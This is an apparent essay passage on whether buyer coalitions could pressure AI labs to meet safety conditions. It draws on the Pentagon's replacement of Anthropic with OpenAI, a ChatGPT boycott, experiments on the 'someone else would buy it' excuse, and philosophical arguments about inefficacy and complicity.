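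### How easily the Pentagon replaced Anthropic

OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified systems hours after Hegseth's order. Google and xAI had also held Pentagon agreements worth up to $200 million since July 2025, so the department had at least three other frontier labs to choose from. At the February meeting, Hegseth had told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised the same concerns.

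It is harder to tell whether OpenAI gave the Pentagon what Anthropic had refused. Kahn reports that OpenAI agreed to "any lawful purpose", the principle the Pentagon had insisted on. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement also included Anthropic's two limits. The company later described a third limit, which ruled out "high-stakes automated decisions" such as social credit systems. OpenAI would run the models in the cloud, keep control of its safety software and involve its own security-cleared staff.

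Kahn suggests the contract may simply have referred to existing law and military policy, which already restricted surveillance of Americans and required human judgment over lethal force. If so, the Pentagon could use the models for anything those rules allowed, and the limits would last only as long as the rules did. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, and later apologised for the memo.

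A safety-conditioned coalition could run into the same problem. Suppose its contract requires labs to follow "all applicable safety standards". A lab could agree to that term without changing its practices if no standard yet applies to its newest models. The members would think they had found a compliant supplier, and the labs that had refused would lose business to a lab that behaved no differently.

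The Pentagon also found Anthropic harder to give up than its public statements suggested. Hegseth had said Claude had "exquisite capabilities", and the military had already built it into many of its systems. On 4 March, five days after Hegseth announced the designation, a senior Pentagon official was still exchanging draft contract terms with Amodei and wrote that they were "very close". In April, Anthropic announced a more capable model, Mythos, and news reports soon said that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was using it.

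Members of a purchasing coalition could face the same temptation if the lab they were boycotting released a much better model. Companies that already use several labs' models would find it easier to keep boycotting. Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" from leaving Anthropic because it did not depend on a single lab for any part of its work.

### Why Anthropic's growth does not measure replacement

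The Decoder's *Anthropic nears $20 billion revenue run rate despite Pentagon feud* reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $19 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025 and about $14 billion a few weeks earlier. The company earned about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, nearly twice what it had reportedly expected for the whole year. These figures could suggest that other customers had replaced the Pentagon's business many times over.

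But the loss was too small to show up in these figures. If Anthropic had lost the full $150 million a year in Pentagon contracts and replaced none of it, its annualised revenue would have been $19 billion instead of $19.15 billion. The Decoder attributes the growth to demand for Anthropic's models and products, especially the programming tool Claude Code. Most of those customers would presumably have come without the dispute.

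Most of the larger losses also never happened. Government users had up to six months to stop using Claude, and Lin blocked the broadest measures after one month. When the government argued that Anthropic's rising valuation undermined its claim to need protection, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California replied that the increase reflected the injunction. Because Anthropic kept those sales, the dispute doesn't show how well it would have replaced them.

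Losing the Pentagon as a customer probably freed little computing capacity for Anthropic to sell to others. Anthropic provided only the model for the Pentagon's systems, and the military used it through partners' platforms. If those partners also supplied the chips, the loss left little of Anthropic's own computing idle.

The dispute itself attracted some new customers. O'Brien and Toropin report that more than a million people signed up for Claude each day in the first week of March, and they attribute this to people siding with Anthropic. Five days at that rate would add five million people. If one in eight of them paid $20 a month for a year, they would bring in $150 million, enough to replace the Pentagon contracts.

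One in eight is probably too optimistic, because few consumers pay for AI services, and some of these people would have signed up anyway. Only new subscribers who came because of the break with the Pentagon would count toward *r*, the revenue replacement rate.

A lab that refused a safety condition could not expect the same help from new customers. People signed up for Claude because they admired Anthropic for keeping its limits on surveillance and weapons, and few of them would reward a lab for keeping outside testers away from its models. Some businesses might prefer a lab that released models sooner, but they would choose it for its products rather than to support its refusal.

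### The ChatGPT boycott and OpenAI's amended contract

Some people who objected to OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon called for a boycott of ChatGPT, but it is unclear how many took part. A surge of sign-ups moved Claude past ChatGPT and Gemini to become the top AI app in Apple's store in more than 20 countries. But app rankings reflect new downloads, and someone who installs Claude may keep paying for ChatGPT. No independent count of the subscriptions people cancelled because of the agreement appears to be public.

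The 700,000 pledges that the QuitGPT campaign reported are inconclusive evidence, partly because the campaign was also connected with political donations. Some of the people who pledged may have had no subscription to cancel, and others may not have cancelled.

Still, the figure helps estimate what a boycott of that size could cost. OpenAI's subscribers paid about $50 each in the third quarter of 2026. If 700,000 of them had left for a year and nobody had replaced them, the company would have lost about $140 million. That is about 0.35% of a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate, but more than the $100 million a year that Anthropic's Pentagon agreement could have paid. A boycott far too small to threaten the company can therefore make a single contract unprofitable.

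OpenAI amended its agreement with the Pentagon within about a week. Altman said he should not have rushed a deal that "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Public criticism plausibly contributed to the change, given the timing and his concern for appearances. Lost subscription revenue is a less likely explanation because the company had seen only a few days of cancellations, though it may have feared many more.

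OpenAI was also under pressure from its own staff. Kahn reports that many employees had signed an open letter supporting Amodei's position, and Altman had publicly supported the same limits before the deal. OpenAI can replace a $20 subscriber much more easily than an experienced researcher. Without evidence of how its executives decided, nobody can separate the boycott's influence from that of employees, journalists and Altman's second thoughts.

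Even if consumers were entirely responsible for the amendment, it changed only one customer's contract and did not commit OpenAI to training or testing its models differently for everyone else. The Pentagon had moved some of its business from Anthropic to OpenAI while some consumers had moved the other way, much as in reshuffling.

### What other buyers could copy

Ordinary companies cannot designate a lab a supply chain risk or threaten to use the law to take its product. They would have to negotiate their condition into each supplier's contract. A large bank might persuade a small software company to give up a lab's models, but it could not order Amazon to stop selling computing power to that lab.

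Private buyers, unlike the Pentagon, may leave a lab because they dislike its chief executive's opinions. Lin's ruling rested partly on the First Amendment, which stops the government from punishing people for their speech but does not apply to private companies. If banks organised a joint boycott, their main legal worry would be competition law.

Public agencies, such as the members of the GovAI Coalition, would need to be more careful. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor, but objected to the punishment that came with that choice. An American city could probably require models to pass an outside test if its procurement rules allowed it. It would have a much weaker legal case if it announced that it was excluding a lab for criticising the city's policy, or told its contractors to avoid the lab in all their other work.

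The dispute also doesn't show how large a coalition would have to be. The Pentagon contract was too small for a serious test, and the courts stopped the much larger loss before Anthropic had to bear it. Anthropic might have accepted the terms after a year without business from Pentagon contractors, or it might have held out as long as it had other customers. Its rapid growth made waiting easier than it would be for a lab with flat sales.

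Anthropic warns in its prospectus that customers could delay or forgo purchases, or demand extra contractual protections, because of the dispute (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). This could make it harder to assemble a coalition that buys only from labs that meet a safety condition. If Anthropic were the only lab to meet the condition, a company with defence contracts would need another lab's models for its military work, so it could join only if the coalition exempted those purchases from its boycott.

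## Whether being replaceable excuses a buyer: experiments and ethical arguments

OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. A bank that is thinking of leaving a lab can expect other customers to take its place too, and may conclude that it might as well stay. Its argument would run like this:

1. If we stop buying from the lab, someone else will buy the capacity we give up.
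2. So our purchases make no difference to how the lab behaves.
3. Buying is wrong only if it makes a difference.
4. So we do nothing wrong by buying.

Step 1 amounts to the claim that volume leakage is 100%, which may be true while a lab's capacity is fixed. But step 2 does not follow from it. If outside buyers take every unit at a discount, the lab still loses money, and a large enough loss could change its mind. Step 2 can also be true when step 1 is false, because a lab that loses 0.01% of its revenue and replaces none of it will probably carry on as before. Step 3 is a moral claim, so no estimate of leakage can settle it.

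### How people use the excuse

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, offered 252 people, mostly students, a choice between receiving €10 and saving a mouse's life. (A laboratory had bred the mice but could not use them and would have killed them all, so the experiment saved some. Participants learned this only afterwards.) Of those who decided alone about one mouse, 46% took the money. Others decided simultaneously in groups of eight, and if at least one member took the money, eight mice died. In these groups, 59% of members took it, and the mice died in every group.

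A second experiment, with 481 people, replaced the mice with a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer. When people decided alone, 40% kept €10 for themselves instead. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice cancelled everyone's donation, 58% kept the money. When the groups played again, knowing how the first round had ended, the share rose to 71%, while people who decided alone behaved much as before. If buyers react similarly, a failed boycott could make the next one harder to organise.

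In some groups, members chose one after another and could see earlier choices. Of the 153 people who knew that someone had already cancelled the donation, only eight turned down the €10.

Falk and colleagues explain these choices with a rule. Someone who cares about consequences refuses the €10 only if the value they place on the mice, multiplied by the chance that refusing will save them, is more than €10. If they see a one in four chance that all the others will refuse, they have to value the mice at more than €40 to refuse too. The researchers used the choices to estimate how much participants valued the mice, and calculated that a group of three could settle with 14%, 66% or 86% of people taking the money, depending on what they expected of one another. In a group of eight, nearly everyone who cared about consequences would take it.

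Believing the excuse can therefore make it true. If each bank expects the others to keep buying, they all keep buying, including those that would have preferred to leave together. A purchasing coalition can change those expectations by getting its members to commit, which no participant in these experiments could do.

#### Whether a social norm stops it

People may be less willing to use the excuse that someone else would do it anyway when they know others condemn the action. *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), a working paper, reported that participants did not use this excuse when a social norm classified the selfish action as immoral. Without such a norm, they were more inclined to act selfishly if another participant could do so in their place. The published version (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) was more cautious, calling the data "consistent with the possibility" that a clear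 norm limits the excuse.

*Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2024) found that a norm was not enough in its experimental markets. Five buyers and five sellers traded an imaginary good for real money, and each trade cancelled a €1.50 donation to UNICEF for measles vaccines. In one version, each trader could make at most three trades, so anyone who held back reduced the total number of trades. In another, any trader could make all 15 trades, so others could replace anyone who held back. Each version had 100 participants.

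The last few trades gave the buyer and seller only €0.20 to share. 32% of traders tried to make such trades when they could limit the total, compared with 83% when others could replace them. Participants considered trading about equally inappropriate in both versions, so they still accepted the norm against it, but many no longer followed it. Traders were also more active when the researchers led them to believe that many others were trading.

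It isn't clear why the two sets of results differ. Competition may have weakened the norm's influence, or participants may have felt less strongly about vaccine donations than about the harm in the other experiments. A coalition would be safer assuming that members will not follow a published statement of principles unless someone checks what they buy.

*Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* re-examined a well-known experiment that seemed to show that markets make people less moral, and found that repeated play caused the effect. But repetition cannot explain the gap between 32% and 83%, because both groups traded for the same number of rounds.

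#### Someone else will buy it, or it will go to waste

*Consumption Choices and Policy Preferences under Social Interdependence* (Holzmann, 2026) reports an experiment, conducted jointly with Alexander Danzer, on a representative sample of 2,408 German adults. Participants chose between cheaper products with higher emissions, such as a flight, and more expensive ones with lower emissions, such as a train journey. Choosing the cheaper product could earn them the price difference, while the more expensive one could lead to a donation that reduced emissions.

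Some participants read that someone else might buy the cheaper product if they did not. This raised the share who chose an ordinary cotton shirt over an organic one by 7 percentage points, and the share who chose the flight by about as much. It had no significant effect on the choice between apples from New Zealand and Germany. Neutral information about the same products raised the share who chose the ordinary shirt by about 5 points and had no clear effect on the other two choices. The difference between the effects of the excuse and the neutral information was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that the excuse had more effect than the information.

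Other participants read that the product might go to waste, for example because the plane seat would stay empty. This raised choice of the higher-emission option by 12 points for the shirt and the flight and by 8 points for the apples, significantly more than neutral information did. The two excuses contradict each other, since one assumes that leakage is total and the other that there is none, yet both made people more willing to buy. A bank could similarly reason that others will use the lab's chips or, if they won't, that the chips will stand idle. Evidence about leakage may not persuade a buyer who is looking for a reason to keep buying.

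#### From €10 to a company's contract

These experiments are better evidence that being replaceable can weaken people's restraint than they are of how much it would weaken a company's. A procurement manager spends the employer's money and has to justify the choice to colleagues, and a contract worth millions gets more thought than a €0.20 trade.

Companies also differ in how many people must approve a purchase. In the mouse experiment, one person who took the money was enough to cause the harm. Similarly, if any department can buy its own AI subscription, one department is enough to make the company a customer. But if the legal, security and purchasing teams must all approve a supplier, one objector can block the contract, so nobody can assume that an objection is pointless. Falk and colleagues recommend that organisations give individual members responsibility for outcomes. A coalition could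 ask each member to name one person who must approve every AI contract, including those that individual departments sign.

### A small chance of making a large difference

The most common reply to the bank's argument is that the bank cannot be sure its purchase makes no difference. The philosopher Peter Singer made this reply about meat in *Utilitarianism and Vegetarianism* (1980). One person who gives up chicken may not save any birds, but every 10,000 new vegetarians might lead to one fewer large chicken farm. Each new vegetarian therefore has a small chance of being the one who completes a group of 10,000 and so spares a great many birds.

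In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Shelly Kagan (2011) calculated a buyer's expected effect using the example of a butcher who orders chickens in batches of 25. Most customers have no effect on the order, but every 25th sale leads the butcher to order another batch. A customer who does not know how many chickens the butcher has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of causing the deaths of 25 birds. The expected effect of buying one chicken is therefore one dead chicken, the same as if the butcher ordered each bird separately.

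This reply deals with orders that come in batches, but it does not remove leakage. If a customer gives up one chicken, and the lower price leads other people to eat half a chicken more, total consumption is expected to fall by only half a chicken.

Mark Budolfson objected that a buyer's chance of changing how much is produced can be much smaller than the average suggests. In *The Inefficacy Objection to Consequentialism and the Problem with the Expected Consequences Response* (2019), he describes a man who prints 20,000 T-shirts every month although he never sells more than about 16,000. Sales would have to rise well above their usual range before he printed more, so one extra customer has almost no chance of changing how many he prints. Budolfson argues that real supply chains have similar slack, because waste and stockpiles absorb small changes in demand before they reach the producer.

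How much slack exists is an empirical question. Steven McMullen and Matthew Halteman reply in *Against Inefficacy Objections* (2019) that companies in competitive food markets have strong reasons to adjust to even small changes in sales.

Budolfson's objection is probably stronger for a purchasing coalition than for meat. A butcher orders repeatedly, so on any given day a customer's purchase could be close to triggering the next order. But a lab decides once whether to accept a safety condition, and a buyer such as a bank may know that the coalition is far too small to persuade it.

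#### A coalition of 400 that needs 600

Suppose a lab earns $10 billion a year. Meeting the coalition's condition would cost it 3% of revenue. If it refused, it could replace half of the revenue it lost, so its compliance threshold is 6%. Each member spends $1 million a year, so the coalition needs 600 members. A bank is deciding whether to join, which would cost it $200,000 a year because the alternative models are slightly worse. The bank believes the lab's compliance would benefit the world by $2 billion a year, after subtracting the lab's costs.

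By Kagan's reasoning, if the bank thinks any number of others from 0 to 999 is equally likely to join, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the 600th member, so the expected benefit of joining is $2 million a year, ten times the cost.

The bank can probably forecast better than that. The table assumes that the bank's forecasts are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 50 members, so they are usually right to within 50.

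| Other members the bank expects | Chance that the bank is decisive | Expected benefit per year |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 in 345,000 | $5,800 |
| 450 | 1 in 11,000 | $190,000 |
| 500 | 1 in 890 | $2.2 million |
| 550 | 1 in 200 | $9.9 million |
| 600 | 1 in 125 | $16 million |

If 400 other members are expected, the benefit is far below the $200,000 cost, as Budolfson's objection would predict. But if 500 are expected, the benefit is eleven times the cost. Recruiting the first few hundred members is therefore the hardest part, and a conditional pledge would make it easier.

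Leakage affects the result mainly by changing how many members the coalition needs. If the lab could replace three quarters of its lost revenue instead of half, the coalition would need 1,200 members, and the benefit in every row of the table would be close to zero.

The bank may also be unsure how many members the coalition needs before the lab gives in. Suppose 400 others have joined without success, and the bank thinks the threshold is equally likely to be any number from 401 to 2,000. Its chance of being the decisive next member is then 1 in 1,600, and the expected benefit of joining is $1.25 million. So a bank with only a vague idea of how many more members are needed may have good reason to join, even though it would have almost none if it knew the coalition was 200 short.

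### Taking part without making a difference

Falk and colleagues quote Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer who helped hide Enron's losses before its bankruptcy. Fastow said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it."

Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people can be accountable for a harm even if their own actions made no noticeable difference to it. One of his examples is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945, which involved so many aircraft that no single crew noticeably affected the destruction. Kutz argues that crew members were still accountable for it because each intentionally took part in what they did together. On this view, step 3 of the bank's argument is false.

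A bank that buys AI is less obviously taking part in a joint effort than the bomber crews, who shared a plan to destroy a city. The bank wants software that answers its customers' questions, and it may well wish that the lab tested its models more carefully. It is more closely connected to the lab's safety practices if it chose the lab because skipping tests let the lab release models sooner, or if it pays the lab to develop a new model. Kutz also discusses looser groups, such as people whose separate choices damage the environment, but the case for accountability is weaker where nobody shares a goal.

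Critics have also questioned the principle itself. John Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, argues that taking part in another's wrong requires contributing causally to it. A bank's payments to the lab might count as a causal contribution, since the lab does spend the money, even if it would have got the same sum elsewhere.

Julia Nefsky (2015), in *Fairness, Participation, and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, objects that theories like Kutz's miss what troubles people about such cases. If refusing would do nothing about the harm, it is hard to see why the harm should be a reason to refuse. The bank would avoid taking part in the harm, but the lab would carry on.

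In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), Nefsky argues that an act can help bring about an outcome without being decisive, provided the outcome is still possible but might not happen because too few people act that way. The 401st member of a coalition that needs 600 can help in this sense, as long as another 199 might still join.

Few participants in the experiments refused on principle. In the mouse experiment, 18% of those who were certain they could not save the mice still turned down the money. A coalition that appealed only to buyers who would leave even if leaving had no effect would probably stay small.

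### What the bank should do

Suppose first that leakage is total, so other buyers would replace all the revenue the lab lost. Leaving then puts no financial pressure on the lab, however many members the coalition has. A bank that decides by expected consequences can keep buying, unless it thinks the publicity from leaving would sway the lab. It would do better to offer to pay for outside testing or to support a law requiring it.

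The bank might even do harm by leaving. In 2016, members of the British parliament wanted to suspend arms sales to Saudi Arabia. Falk and colleagues recount that Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, replied that other countries would supply the weapons with fewer scruples. Similarly, AI capacity that a hospital leaves unused could go to a customer that uses it to commit fraud. Falk and colleagues suspect that such arguments are often excuses. A hospital that relied on one should have some evidence about who would replace it.

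On Nefsky's view, the bank has no reason to leave as a way of putting financial pressure on the lab, because that cannot succeed. It still has a reason to leave on Kutz's view if buying from the lab makes it a participant in something wrong.

When leakage is partial, a bank that decides by expected consequences should join if it expects 500 other members and stay out if it expects 400. Nefsky's view supports joining in both cases if membership could still reach 600, though a remote chance of that might not be worth $200,000 a year. A conditional pledge lets members keep buying until enough others have signed, which conflicts with Kutz's view because, if buying is wrong, the bank should stop now.

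The bank usually won't know how much revenue the lab could replace. Suppose the bank expects 500 other members and thinks the lab is equally likely to be able to replace half of its lost revenue or all of it. The expected benefit of joining falls from $2.2 million to $1.1 million, which is still more than five times the cost. The bank would have to be over 90% sure that the lab could replace all of the revenue for staying out to be the better choice. The possibility that someone else will buy is therefore a much weaker excuse for staying out than the certainty that someone will, at least when the coalition is within reach of its threshold.
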